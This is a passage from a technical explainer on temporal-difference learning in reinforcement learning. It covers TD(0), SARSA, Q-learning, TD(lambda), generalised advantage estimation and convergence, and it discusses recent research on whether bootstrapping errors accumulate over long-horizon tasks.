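In the first run, the TD target for A is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, because B's estimate is still zero when the agent leaves A. B's estimate then moves halfway from 0 to 10, to 5. In the second run, the target for A is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and A's estimate moves halfway there. The Monte Carlo target for A is 9 in both runs, so the Monte Carlo estimate rises faster and is closer to the true value of 7.56. When a reward comes at the end of a long run, TD(0) needs many runs before the reward affects the estimate for the starting state, just as dynamic programming needs many sweeps.

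TD(0) has an advantage when something changes during a run. Suppose the third run begins in the same way, which raises A's estimate to 4.5, but the attempt at B then fails and returns the agent to A with no reward. The target for B is 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, so B's estimate falls immediately from 7.5 to 5.78. Because TD(0) does not wait for an outcome, it can also learn in a task that never ends.

### Why an estimate can be a better target than the outcome

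An estimate can be a better learning target than the actual outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game in which a program knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. In one game, the program reaches a new position, then the bad one, and happens to win. A Monte Carlo learner would rate the new position as a certain win, since a win is the only outcome that has ever followed it. The TD target is a 10% chance of winning, which draws on every earlier game that passed through the bad position and leaves out the latest win, which was mostly luck.

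The example with states A and B shows how much noise this can remove. The return from A has a variance of 3.07 because the number of failed attempts differs from run to run. But the agent always moves from A to B with reward 0, so if the estimate for B were correct, the TD target for A would always be 7.56. At B, the target would have a variance of 2.55, compared with 3.79 for the return, because it would depend only on whether the next attempt succeeds. In practice, the estimate for B contains errors, which add bias or noise to A's target.

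Greydanus and Olah (2019), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, describe the gain by looking at paths that cross. Suppose two runs start in different places, pass through the same state and end differently. Monte Carlo estimation bases each starting state's value on the ending of its own run. TD learning bases both values on an average of the two endings, as if the agent had also made the two runs that switch paths at the crossing. The two runs give four possible paths if they cross once and 2,048 if they cross ten times.

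Greydanus and Olah argue that TD tends to do better than Monte Carlo with value tables because it never averages over fewer paths and often averages over more. The count of 2,048 paths exaggerates the benefit, since these paths recombine the same few segments and are far less informative than 2,048 independent runs. But the principle is sound as long as what happens after two paths cross does not depend on how the agent reached the crossing.

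### Eight runs with two answers

An example from Sutton and Barto's textbook isolates this assumption. It also has two states named A and B, but it is a separate problem, with no discounting. The agent has observed eight runs:

- One run started at A, moved to B with reward 0 and ended with reward 0.
- Six runs started at B and ended with reward 1.
- One run started at B and ended with reward 0.

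Both methods process these eight runs repeatedly, with a small step size, until the estimates stop changing. Both give V(B) = 3/4, since six of the eight visits to B brought a reward of 1. Monte Carlo gives V(A) = 0, because the only run from A had a return of 0. TD gives V(A) = 3/4, because A led to B with no reward and B is worth 3/4.

The Monte Carlo answer fits the observed returns as closely as possible. Its squared errors total 1.5, all from B, and the TD answer adds 0.56 for the run from A. The TD answer is the exact value in the model that best fits the observed transitions. In that model, A always leads to B, and B gives a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. Sutton and Barto call this the certainty-equivalence estimate, because it is the value we would compute if we knew the fitted model was correct.

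Which estimate is better depends on whether the Markov property holds. If B is the same situation however the agent reached it, all eight runs are evidence about what follows A, and 3/4 is the more sensible estimate. The return of 0 on the one run from A is then unsurprising, since a quarter of visits to B end that way. But if passing through A changes what happens at B, perhaps because the agent uses up something at A that it needs later, only the first run is relevant. The estimate of 0 is then based on the right evidence, although that evidence is a single run.

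When the property fails, more data will not correct TD(0)'s estimates. In the earlier variant, the exit works less often after a failed attempt, and the agent cannot tell the attempts apart. TD(0) values B at 7.25, which differs from the value on a first arrival (7.58), the value on later arrivals (6.37), and the average over all arrivals (6.77). One third of all attempts succeed, and TD(0) applies that rate to every return to B, although an agent that has already failed is less likely to succeed.

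### SARSA and Q-learning

To choose actions without a model, the agent needs Q instead of V. SARSA applies the TD update to Q and takes its name from the sequence it uses (state, action, reward, state, action):

Q(s_t,a_t) ← Q(s_t,a_t) + α [ r_t + γ Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) − Q(s_t,a_t) ]

Here a_{t+1} is the action the agent actually takes next. In Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, the target uses the action with the highest estimate, whether or not the agent takes it:

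Q(s_t,a_t) ← Q(s_t,a_t) + α [ r_t + γ max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) − Q(s_t,a_t) ]

Suppose the agent in the running example can again settle for 7 at B, and that it tries half the time and settles the other half. SARSA's estimate for trying converges to 8.05, the correct value for an agent that will keep settling half the time after a failure. Q-learning's estimate converges to 8.40, the value for an agent that always tries. Both methods can learn from the same experience, and their estimates differ only because their targets differ. SARSA is on-policy, and Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the values of the best policy while the agent follows another one.

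The difference matters when exploration is dangerous. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for falling, and it moves at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning finds the shortest path, along the edge, which is optimal for an agent that never moves at random. SARSA finds a longer path further from the cliff because its estimates account for occasional random falls. While both agents keep exploring, the one using SARSA collects more reward.

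SARSA's target also has avoidable noise. When the agent reaches B from A, the target for A is 7.24 if it is about to try and 6.30 if it is about to settle. Expected SARSA always uses the average weighted by the policy's probabilities, 6.77. Greydanus and Olah point out that this average can use any other policy's probabilities instead, which makes off-policy learning much more convenient. For example, to estimate the value of always trying, a designer only has to set the probability of trying to 1 in the target, provided that the records contain some attempts. Importance sampling has to weight whole runs, which makes its estimates noisy.

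Taking a maximum biases value estimates upward, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. This bias can become serious with neural networks.

### Between one step and the whole run

The agent can also observe several rewards before it uses an estimate. The n-step return is

G_t^(n) = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + ... + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n−1} + γ^n V(s_{t+n})

With n = 1, this is the TD(0) target. If n reaches past the end of the run, it is the complete return. The robot system $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ uses an n-step return to calculate advantages.

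A larger n reduces the influence of wrong estimates. The largest error in the expected n-step return is at most γ^n times the largest error in the table's estimates. With γ = 0.9, this limit is 90% of the table's largest error for n = 1 and about 35% for n = 10. But a larger n also adds random variation to the target, because the target includes n rewards instead of one.

TD(λ) avoids committing to a single n by averaging the n-step returns for every n, with weights that shrink by a factor λ (lambda) at each step:

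G_t^λ = (1 − λ) [ G_t^(1) + λ G_t^(2) + λ² G_t^(3) + ... ]

With λ = 0.5, the one-step return has weight 1/2, the two-step return 1/4, and so on. Setting λ = 0 gives TD(0), hence the name, and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo target.

Sutton found a way to apply this formula step by step, without waiting for the end of the run. Each new TD error changes the estimates for the current state and the states before it, and the change is multiplied by γλ for each step back. In the example's first run, the TD error at B is 10, so B's estimate rises by 0.5 × 10 = 5. With λ = 0.5, A's estimate rises by 0.5 × 0.45 × 10 = 2.25, halfway between the 0 of TD(0) and the 4.5 of the Monte Carlo update.

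Why this works is easiest to see at λ = 1. If the estimates stay fixed during a run, the Monte Carlo error is a discounted sum of TD errors:

G_t − V(s_t) = δ_t + γ δ_{t+1} + γ² δ_{t+2} + ...

Each estimate after the first appears twice in the sum, once with a plus sign as the next state's value and once with a minus sign as the current state's value, and the two cancel. For example, suppose the estimates are 6 for A and 8 for B, and the first attempt succeeds. The TD errors are 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2 and 10 − 8 = 2, and 1.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3, which is the return of 9 minus the estimate of 6. Sutton used an undiscounted version of this identity to prove that TD(1) makes the same total change over a run as ordinary supervised learning on the outcome. TD(1) spreads the computation over the run and doesn't need to store every step, so for runs of up to M steps it may need only 1/M of the memory and peak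 computing speed.

Sutton compared settings of λ on a random walk over five states in a row. Each walk starts in the middle, and at every step the walker moves left or right with equal probability. A walk that leaves on the left has outcome 0, and one that leaves on the right has outcome 1, so the correct values from left to right are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. An average walk lasts nine steps. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and measured how far the learned values were from the correct ones.

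In one experiment, the program went through each training set repeatedly until the estimates stopped changing. TD(0) had the lowest error, and the error increased with λ, reaching its highest with the Monte Carlo method. The Monte Carlo estimates necessarily fit the ten observed walks best, but they were further from the true values because they also fit chance patterns in those walks. In a second experiment, the program processed each walk only once. Monte Carlo was again the worst, but the best setting was around λ = 0.3, because TD(0) is slow to carry information back from the ends of the row in a single pass.

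The random walk is small and has the Markov property, so it suits TD learning. The results on it are good evidence that bootstrapping can make better use of limited data, but the best λ for other problems has to be found by experiment. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a neural network trained with TD(λ), learned to play backgammon at the level of expert human players, which showed that the method could also work on a far larger problem.

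### Generalised advantage estimation

The same dial is available when the purpose is to improve a policy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed estimating the advantage of an action by

Â_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + ...

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) estimates the advantage as the λ-return minus V(s_t). It is the usual way to calculate advantages in PPO when there is a critic.

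At λ = 1, the sum is G_t − V(s_t), as in REINFORCE with a baseline. The critic's later estimates cancel, so its errors cannot bias the policy gradient. At λ = 0, the advantage is the single TD error r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). An error in V(s_t) still doesn't bias the gradient, because V(s_t) depends only on the state and acts as a baseline. But an error in V(s_{t+1}) biases the gradient, because the next state depends on the action. If the critic overestimates a state's value, the policy learns to favour actions that lead there.

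Estimating value from later estimates improves credit assignment. In the earlier example, a language model's answer has a 60% chance of being right until a mistake at token 300 reduces the chance to 5%. Suppose the critic is correct, there is no discounting, and the answer turns out wrong after many more tokens. With λ = 1, every token up to and including the mistake gets an advantage of −0.60, so the sound tokens receive as much blame as the mistake. With λ = 0, token 300 gets −0.55 and the tokens before it get zero. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, token 300 still gets about −0.55, the token ten places earlier gets −0.33, and the one a hundred places earlier gets −0.003.

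If the critic's estimate fell only at token 310, λ = 0 would penalize token 310 but not the actual mistake at token 300, while λ = 0.95 would still give token 300 much of the penalty. The best λ therefore depends on how accurate the critic is and how long the runs are, and some systems for training language models adjust λ to the length of the answer.

### When the estimates converge

TD learning is guaranteed to converge when the value table has a separate entry for every state. McGill University's lecture slides *Why do policy evaluation algorithms work?* build on the convergence argument for dynamic programming. The average TD(0) target for a state equals the value a dynamic programming sweep would assign to it, so the average update brings the table closer to the true values, with the largest error shrinking by at least a factor of γ. The n-step target shrinks this error by γ^n. TD(λ)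 uses a weighted average of n-step targets, which shrinks the error by a factor of γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) for every λ from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.9 at λ = 0, 0.82 at λ = 0.5 and 0.47 at λ = 0.9.

Individual updates are noisy, so the proof needs further conditions. The agent must keep visiting every state, the updates must have finite variance, and the step sizes must satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions. Their sum must be infinite, so that the estimates can recover from any starting point, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfies both conditions, but a constant step size fails the second. For example, if B's estimate starts at the correct 8.40 and α stays at 0.5, a single attempt changes it to 9.20 or 7.61, and because later attempts keep moving it, the estimate never converges.

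Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges to the optimal values under similar conditions, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. SARSA reaches the optimal values only if the agent also gradually stops exploring. All these results describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, and they do not guarantee good estimates after any practical amount. They also assume that the estimates are stored in a table. When states share the parameters of a neural network, an update for one state changes the estimates for others, and the estimates can even diverge.

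### How much variance bootstrapping removes

Textbooks often say that TD learning has lower variance because it replaces a noisy outcome with a stable estimate. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction Using Control Variates* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete. If the table starts with the true values, each TD update adds noise to it, and later updates use the noisy estimates as targets.

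They analyse a simplified procedure that works in phases. In each phase, the program samples n trajectories of k steps from every state, averages their k-step returns and replaces all the estimates at once. After many phases, the variance of each estimate is no greater than that of a Monte Carlo average of n complete returns, for any k.

The reduction comes from averaging over different next states, whose estimates have errors that partly cancel if they are largely independent. When all n trajectories reach the same state, the average is no more accurate than that state's estimate. In the running example, one-step updates with n = 8 give a long-run variance of 0.39 at B, compared with 0.47 for the average of eight complete returns. The gain is small because every failed attempt leads back to A.

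Pan and Schölkopf tested this explanation on a loop of eight states in which each action brings a reward of +1/4 or −1/4 at random, so every state has a true value of zero. They used γ = 0.99, eight trajectories per state and 2,500 phases, and repeated each run 1,000 times. The Monte Carlo estimate has a standard deviation of 0.63. When the agent always moved on to the next state, all trajectories from a given state ended in the same place, and TD's error settled at the Monte Carlo level for k = 4, 16 and 64. When the agent stayed where it was a quarter of the time, TD's error fell. It is hard to explain why the estimates became more accurate in a more random environment, except by the averaging over different states.

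The comparison with Monte Carlo is less favourable to TD than it may seem, because by the time the bound applies, TD has used data from many phases, while the Monte Carlo average uses only n returns per state. A second result compares the two using the same number of observed steps. If both start from the same estimates and have the same expected result, several phases of short updates have at most the variance of one phase with a single long update. Both results hold for value tables, and the proofs require samples that are independent of the current estimates. An agent that updates its estimates as it moves along its own path may violate this condition, a case Pan and Schölkopf leave open.

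They also show that TD leaves in some noise that could be removed. In direct advantage estimation, an earlier method of theirs, the program estimates each action's advantage along with the values and subtracts it from the reward, which removes the variation caused by the agent's own random choices. In the version of the loop without random transitions, the updates had almost no noise left.

### A comparison on robot tasks

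*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) compreports a comparison of TD and Monte Carlo training in a large neural network. The model, eVTA₀, takes recent camera images and a written instruction and predicts the probability that the robot will complete the task. If success brings a reward of 1 at the end and there is no discounting, this probability is the value function. The paper then uses the predictions as rewards to train the robot's policy.

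Monte Carlo training gives every moment of a successful attempt a target of 1 and every moment of a failed one a target of 0. TD training uses the predicted probability of success one step later as the target, except at the end, where it uses the outcome. If the true chance of success is 50%, the Monte Carlo target has a variance of 0.25. If the next step raises or lowers that chance by five percentage points, a correct TD target has a variance of 0.0025, a hundred times less. Wu and colleagues note that this calculation applies to an ideal target, which requires the network to already predict the probability one step later correctly.

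They trained the model both ways on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and reported these averages over four groups of tasks.

| Measure | TD | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions rise during an expert demonstration (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Predictions fall when the demonstration runs backwards (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Successful attempts rank above failed ones (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
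| Squared error of the final prediction (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The large differences are in the first two rows, which measure whether predictions follow the progress of a demonstration. This is useful in a reward signal but differs from accuracy, because if a policy nearly always succeeds at a task, the correct probability of success is high from the start and has little room to rise. The squared error does measure accuracy, and Monte Carlo training does slightly better on it, but only for the last moment of each attempt, when both methods train on the observed outcome anyway.

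A direct test would restart the robot many times from the same halfway point and compare the predictions with the actual success rate. None of the four measures does this, and Wu and colleagues report no spread across repeated training runs. The comparison therefore supports TD as a way to get informative signals in the middle of a task, but it does not show that TD gives more accurate values there, or that a policy trained on the TD version would do better than one trained on the Monte Carlo version. Amin and colleagues' robots performed well with a value network trained on complete outcomes, so the choice between the two remains open even for similar tasks. Greydanus and Olah point out a risk of bootstrapping in networks. When a network wrongly treats two situations as similar, both methods make bad updates, but TD also spreads the error to earlier states. Researchers separately dispute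 whether such errors grow with the length of the task.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

The name eVTA₀ refers to the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region with many neurons that release dopamine. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, proposed that these neurons signal a TD error. In monkeys, the neurons fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue preceded the juice, the neurons responded to the cue and no longer to the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due. TD errors follow the same pattern, because the cue raises the expected return, juice that arrives as predicted causes no error, and missing juice causes a negative one. Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reported dopamine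 responses in mice that, they argued, a TD error could not explain. They proposed that dopamine instead helps animals look back from a reward to find its cause. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, presented evidence that dopamine controls how fast an animal learns and does not signal the error itself. In defence of the TD account, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, found that a TD model could explain dopamine responses in their own mouse experiments if its states also represented the time between trials. A TD model's predictions depend on what its states contain, and nobody can directly observe which states a mouse's brain uses, so the hypothesis is hard to rule out.

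## Whether bootstrapping errors grow with the length of the task

A TD learner trains each value estimate on the next one, so an error near the end of a task can spread to the estimates for every earlier state. Researchers disagree about how serious this is when a task takes thousands of steps. Seohong Park's post *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) argues that these errors are the main obstacle to learning long tasks from recorded data.

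Park, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasts Q-learning with next-word prediction. A language model's training target is the word that actually came next, so a mistake about one word does not change the target for another. A Q-learning target includes the network's own biased estimate, and the bias builds up as targets are chained together. Park believes current Q-learning does not scale to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. By scaling he means using more data and computing power to solve longer and harder tasks, rather than a larger number of easy ones.

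Park also notes that AlphaGo, OpenAI's Dota 2 program and today's reasoning models all learned from fresh data, and he knows of no comparable success for one-step off-policy learning. This evidence is weak, and Park himself calls it anecdotal. New attempts are easy to generate in games and with language models, so the designers of these systems had little reason to reuse old data. Off-policy learning is more needed in robotics, where it has had smaller successes, such as a robot dog that learned to walk in 20 minutes.

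### Why the errors add up

Take a task with no randomness and no discounting, in which a fixed policy reaches the end after H steps. Let Q_t be the critic's estimate at step t, and let ε_t be its error, the estimate minus the true value. The residual e_t is the amount by which the estimate exceeds its one-step target:

e_t = Q_t − r_t − Q_{t+1}

The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so their residual is zero. Subtracting their equation from this one removes the reward and leaves

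e_t = ε_t − ε_{t+1}, or ε_t = e_t + ε_{t+1}

The error at one step is therefore its own residual plus the error at the next step. If the value at the end is known exactly, repeating the substitution gives

ε_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + ... + e_{H−1}

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues derive this result in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) and point out that it holds for any critic at any stage of training. A residual is a TD error with the opposite sign, so the result is the same as the earlier identity that the TD errors of a run add up to the return minus the estimate. In a random environment, the relation holds on average over runs.

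The training loss measures the size of individual residuals, but the value error is their sum. If three successive estimates each exceed their targets by 0.1, the earliest is 0.3 too high. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee accurate values at the start of a long task.

### How fast they add up

The sum grows slowly if positive and negative residuals cancel, and quickly if they share a sign. Xu and colleagues combine this with the effect of n-step targets in an approximate law for the error at the start:

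(typical start error)² ≈ (H/n) L + (1 − 1/n)² H² A²

L is the mean squared residual for n-step targets, and A is the average advantage, under the target policy, of the recorded actions included in those targets. The L term shrinks as n grows because a chain of H steps needs H/n bootstraps. The A term grows because an n-step target includes rewards from n − 1 further recorded actions, which the target policy might not have chosen. If those actions are worse than the policy's own, each one lowers the target by the size of its advantage, and these errors do not cancel.

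Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1. If they are nearly independent, their variances add, and the error in the start state's value is typically √1000 × 0.1, or about 3.2. If every residual is instead 0.1 in the same direction, the error is 100.

In a 1,000-step task, ten-step targets shorten the chain to 100 links. With residuals of 0.1 at each link, the accumulated error falls from about 3.2 to 1 if the residuals are independent, and from 100 to 10 if they share a sign. But the targets also include 900 recorded actions, and if these are on average 0.01 worse than the target policy's, they add an error of about 9. Ten-step targets then increase the total error if the residuals are independent and reduce it if they share a sign. In the independent case, they help only when the recorded actions are less than about 0.0033 worse on average.

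The law assumes that residuals vary randomly from one training run to another, with a mean of zero, equal variance at every step and little correlation between steps. Xu and colleagues call it schematic and explain when it fails. In a value table that has converged exactly, every residual is zero, so no error accumulates. Negatively correlated residuals can cancel almost completely. But a network that pulls its estimates towards zero when all rewards are negative produces residuals that all have the same sign, so the error grows in proportion to H. The upward bias from taking a maximum over noisy estimates could also push errors in one direction.

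Discounting limits how much error accumulates because each later residual counts for less. With γ = 0.99, the error in the example levels off at about 0.7 for independent residuals and 10 for residuals that all have the same sign, however long the task is. But at this γ, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of only 0.007, so a small error can easily hide it. Park suspects that accumulating bias is the main reason practitioners almost never set γ above 0.999.

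### The combination lock

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea on an artificial task called the combination lock. The lock has H states in a row and two actions in each. One action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, with no discounting. The right action varies at random from state to state, so the network has to memorise the right action for each one.

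One experiment used 1-step or 64-step targets to train a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The data covered every state. Each 64-step recording contained either only right actions or only wrong ones, so the target for a right action never included the effects of a wrong action.

As the lock grew longer, the success rate fell faster with 1-step targets than with 64-step targets. The two versions had similar TD errors, but Park and colleagues found that the 1-step version's estimates were much further from the true values. These errors increased with distance from the goal, as the sum of residuals implies. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

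The fall in success matters as much as the value errors, because large value errors need not lead to bad choices. If a critic overestimates both actions in a state by the same amount, the agent still picks the better one. In this task, large value errors and bad choices evidently occurred together.

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with mistakes in the recordings, replacing each action after the first with the wrong one with a probability of up to 2.2%. At the highest probability, only a quarter of the 64-step recordings were free of mistakes. The 64-step version failed as soon as there were any mistakes. Its targets included the progress lost to a recorded mistake in the value of the action before it, and a mistake at the 4,000th state loses 4,000 steps of progress. The mistakes did not affect the 1-step version, but it still had large errors on long locks.

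On clean data, the 1-step error grew about a thousandfold when the task was lengthened from 512 to 4,096 states. This is far more than the law predicts, though Xu and colleagues take it as support for their analysis. Making a task eight times longer should multiply the error by 2.8 if the residuals are independent and by 8 if they share a sign. The residuals must have grown too, perhaps because a network of the same size had to memorise eight times as many states.

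Unfinished training is another possible cause. Deep Q-learning usually computes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the critic. By default, Xu and colleagues move the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update, so a change in the critic takes roughly 200 updates to reach the copy. Passing information back through 4,096 states one at a time would then take about 800,000 updates, and they trained for one million. Park and colleagues trained for five million, so unfinished training is less likely to explain their results.

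### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues then tested offline reinforcement learning on four simulated robot tasks from the OGBench benchmark. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything new. In one task, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, the arm solves a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid robot finds its way through a giant maze.

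For each task, the researchers generated up to one billion transitions, a thousand times more than in standard datasets. They also removed as many other difficulties as they could, giving the agent exact positions instead of camera images and dropping goals that might require behaviour outside the recorded range. Standard methods performed well on similar recordings with fewer cubes or buttons, which suggests that the data were good enough to learn from.

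On the hard versions, the standard methods stopped improving well short of full success. One of them, SAC+BC, trains a critic with one-step targets and a policy that maximises the critic's estimates while staying close to the recorded actions. With a billion transitions, it succeeded in 16% of attempts at each puzzle and in no attempts with the cubes. Networks of up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, did better on some tasks but mastered none of them. Training for five times as long helped in the maze but made no significant difference elsewhere.

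The team next shortened the chain of bootstraps by giving SAC+BC targets that span 25 or 50 steps. They also introduced SHARSA, which splits the policy into two levels. The upper level proposes 32 subgoals that resemble states reached 25 or 50 steps later in the recordings. It picks the best one using a value function trained with SARSA, which treats each subgoal as a single action. The lower level then imitates recorded actions that lead to such a subgoal. A variant, double SHARSA, also uses a value function to choose among the lower level's actions.

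The table gives success rates in per cent for one billion transitions (100 million in the maze). Hierarchical imitation uses two levels, like SHARSA, but copies the recordings without a value function.

| Task | SAC+BC, 1-step | SAC+BC, n-step | Hierarchical imitation | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 16 | 71 | 5 | 96 | 98 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 16 | 36 | 4 | 71 | 72 |
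| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 27 | 21 | 16 |
| Giant maze | 36 | 91 | 27 | 53 | 68 |

The puzzle and maze results support Park's argument, because longer targets alone made a large difference with networks of the same size. The cube results don't support it, because longer targets left the score at zero and imitation without a value function did slightly better than SHARSA. Park and colleagues attribute such cases to a separate problem with long tasks. Even with perfect values, a policy must represent a complicated relation between the current state, a distant goal and the right next movement, and subgoals simplify that relation.

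Avoiding bootstrapping was not enough either. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which estimates values from the goals that recorded runs reached, scored 76% in the maze but only 19% and 12% on the puzzles. This method has a different weakness because it estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, not the best policy. Still, the comparison shows that accumulated TD error is not the only thing that makes these tasks hard.

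Park and colleagues concede that their remedies only reduce the problem by a constant factor. With 50-step targets, a 1,000-step task needs 20 bootstraps and a 10,000-step task needs 200. The targets also rely on the recorded behaviour being nearly optimal over short stretches. More data did not always help. SHARSA's score with the cubes fell from 36% at 100 million transitions to 21% at a billion. They also cite theoretical work by Zihan Zhang and colleagues suggesting that long horizons need not be a fundamental barrier, but nobody has turned it into a comparable method for deep networks.

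### Choosing where to extend a target

No fixed n suits recordings that mix good and bad actions. Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL) therefore decides at each recorded action whether to extend the target through it:

Y_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) + γ c_{t+1} [Y_{t+1} − Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})]

Y_t is the training target, and c is a gate that is either 0 or 1. When c is 0, Y_t is the ordinary one-step target. When c is 1, Y_t also includes the difference between the next action's value as estimated from the rest of the recording and the critic's current estimate of that value.

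A model trained to imitate the recordings generates N candidate actions, usually four. The gate opens if the critic scores the recorded action at least as high as the best candidate. If the candidates score 5.1, 4.8, 5.6 and 5.0, a recorded action that scores 5.7 extends the target, and one that scores 5.3 ends it.

The rule comes from importance sampling, whose weights depend on the ratio of the target policy π to the recorded policy, here written μ. Many modern robot policies can generate actions but cannot readily supply their probabilities. Xu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering a target policy of the form

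π(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(τ Q(s,a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger τ favours highly rated actions more strongly. In the ratio π/μ, the unknown μ cancels. With a value table, any gate no larger than this ratio leaves the correct values as the solution. As τ grows without limit, the largest such gate, estimated from N proposals, becomes the simple comparison of scores. In practice the comparison uses the critic's own ranking, which Xu and colleagues name as a limitation. If the critic overrates a bad action, the gate lets it through.

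On the combination lock, HQL had smaller errors than both the 1-step and 64-step versions at every length. Xu and colleagues then tested it on six groups of OGBench tasks, with a million updates on recordings followed by a million steps of training with new experience. HQL's average success rate was 74%, compared with 62% for Long-horizon Q-Learning, which adds multi-step constraints to one-step learning, and 49% for the best version with a fixed number of steps, which used 8-step targets. An otherwise identical version without the gate had the worst average of all the methods with fixed targets, which is good evidence that running through every recorded action does harm. But HQL's success rate was only 28% in the giant humanoid maze, where episodes last up to 4,000 steps.

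They also combined the gate with actions grouped into blocks of 25 and tested it on eight manipulation tasks of 1,000 to 5,000 steps from another benchmark, OCBench. The average success rate was 82%, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets. Longer targets did worse on seven of the eight tasks, as the law predicts when recorded actions are poor. These results come from a single training run per task and do not include a version that bootstraps after every block, so they are better evidence of the harm done by bad recorded actions than of the effect of accumulated residuals.

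It is less clear that HQL succeeds by shortening the chain of bootstraps. In the OGBench experiments, 77% of its targets covered one step, 17% covered two and only 6% covered three or more. By the error law, the average of about 1.3 steps would reduce accumulated error by about an eighth if residuals are independent and by less than a quarter if they share a sign. Reductions this small seem unlikely to explain HQL's large gains. Xu and colleagues conclude that HQL helps by choosing which targets to extend, not by extending them far.

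The value of letting the critic choose when to lengthen the target also needs checking. A recorded action no better than the four proposals has a one in five chance of scoring higher than all of them. A gate that opened at random 20% of the time would produce one-step targets 80% of the time, two-step targets 16% and longer ones 4%, which is close to the observed split. The experiments compared the gate with one that is always open and with softer versions, but not with a random gate, which would behave much like TD(λ) with λ = 0.2. If a random gate did nearly as well, the gains would come from occasional longer targets and not from the critic's choice of when to use them.

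### What short segments can leave out

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) proves that if the horizon is shortened by restricting a learner to short segments of recorded runs, the learner may be unable to tell the best policy from a bad one, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

In the simplest example, the agent chooses left or right and then passes through a long corridor. At the end it receives 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. The learner sees only segments of length H that begin after the choice and stop before the reward. These segments look identical for both choices, so no calculation based on them can show that left is better. The same problem arises in another example because the network's description of the state doesn't distinguish between two corridors that end differently.

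In a third example, the learner counts only the rewards within the segment. At each step the agent can take a reward of 1 or decline it, and taking even one leads to a penalty at the end. Suppose there are 11 steps and the penalty is 100. An agent that takes every reward collects 11 within the segment but ends with a total of −89, while an agent that always declines ends with 0. The learner assigns a higher value to taking the rewards because the penalty falls outside the segment.

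Nidadala and Guthi call a problem H-sufficient if segments of length H contain enough information to identify the best policy. Their proofs are correct for the learners they describe, but those learners differ from the ones Park and colleagues tested. An n-step target accounts for what follows the segment by ending with an estimate of the value of the state reached. In the third example, if the state records whether the agent has taken a reward, the penalty lowers that estimate, and bootstrapping carries that information back to earlier states.

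Whether bootstrapping works depends heavily on what the state includes. One-step TD learns from segments of a single step, the shortest possible, yet its tabular version converges under the conditions given earlier, which include the Markov property. In the corridor examples, bootstrapping fails because the first choice is hidden from the learner or removed from the state. It fails for the same reason when a real robot's observations leave out something that matters later. Nidadala and Guthi present their result as complementary to the experiments of Park and colleagues. The result implies that success on benchmarks with exact, complete states may not carry over to tasks where important information is missing.

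### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test would measure the residuals along whole trajectories, not just their average size. Their mean would show whether they share a sign, and their correlations would show how much they cancel. Researchers could then lengthen a task while keeping the residuals at each step the same size. If the error in the starting state's value followed the predicted sum of the residuals, accumulation would be the cause. If that error grew only when the residuals grew, a network that fits each step more accurately would be the better remedy.

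Experiments should control for training time in the same way. One-step learners should receive more updates on longer tasks, enough for their estimates to stop changing. If the errors then disappeared, one-step learning would be slow on long tasks but not fundamentally limited. The required computation would still matter for Park's claim about scaling, and it would be useful to measure how it grows with the number of steps.

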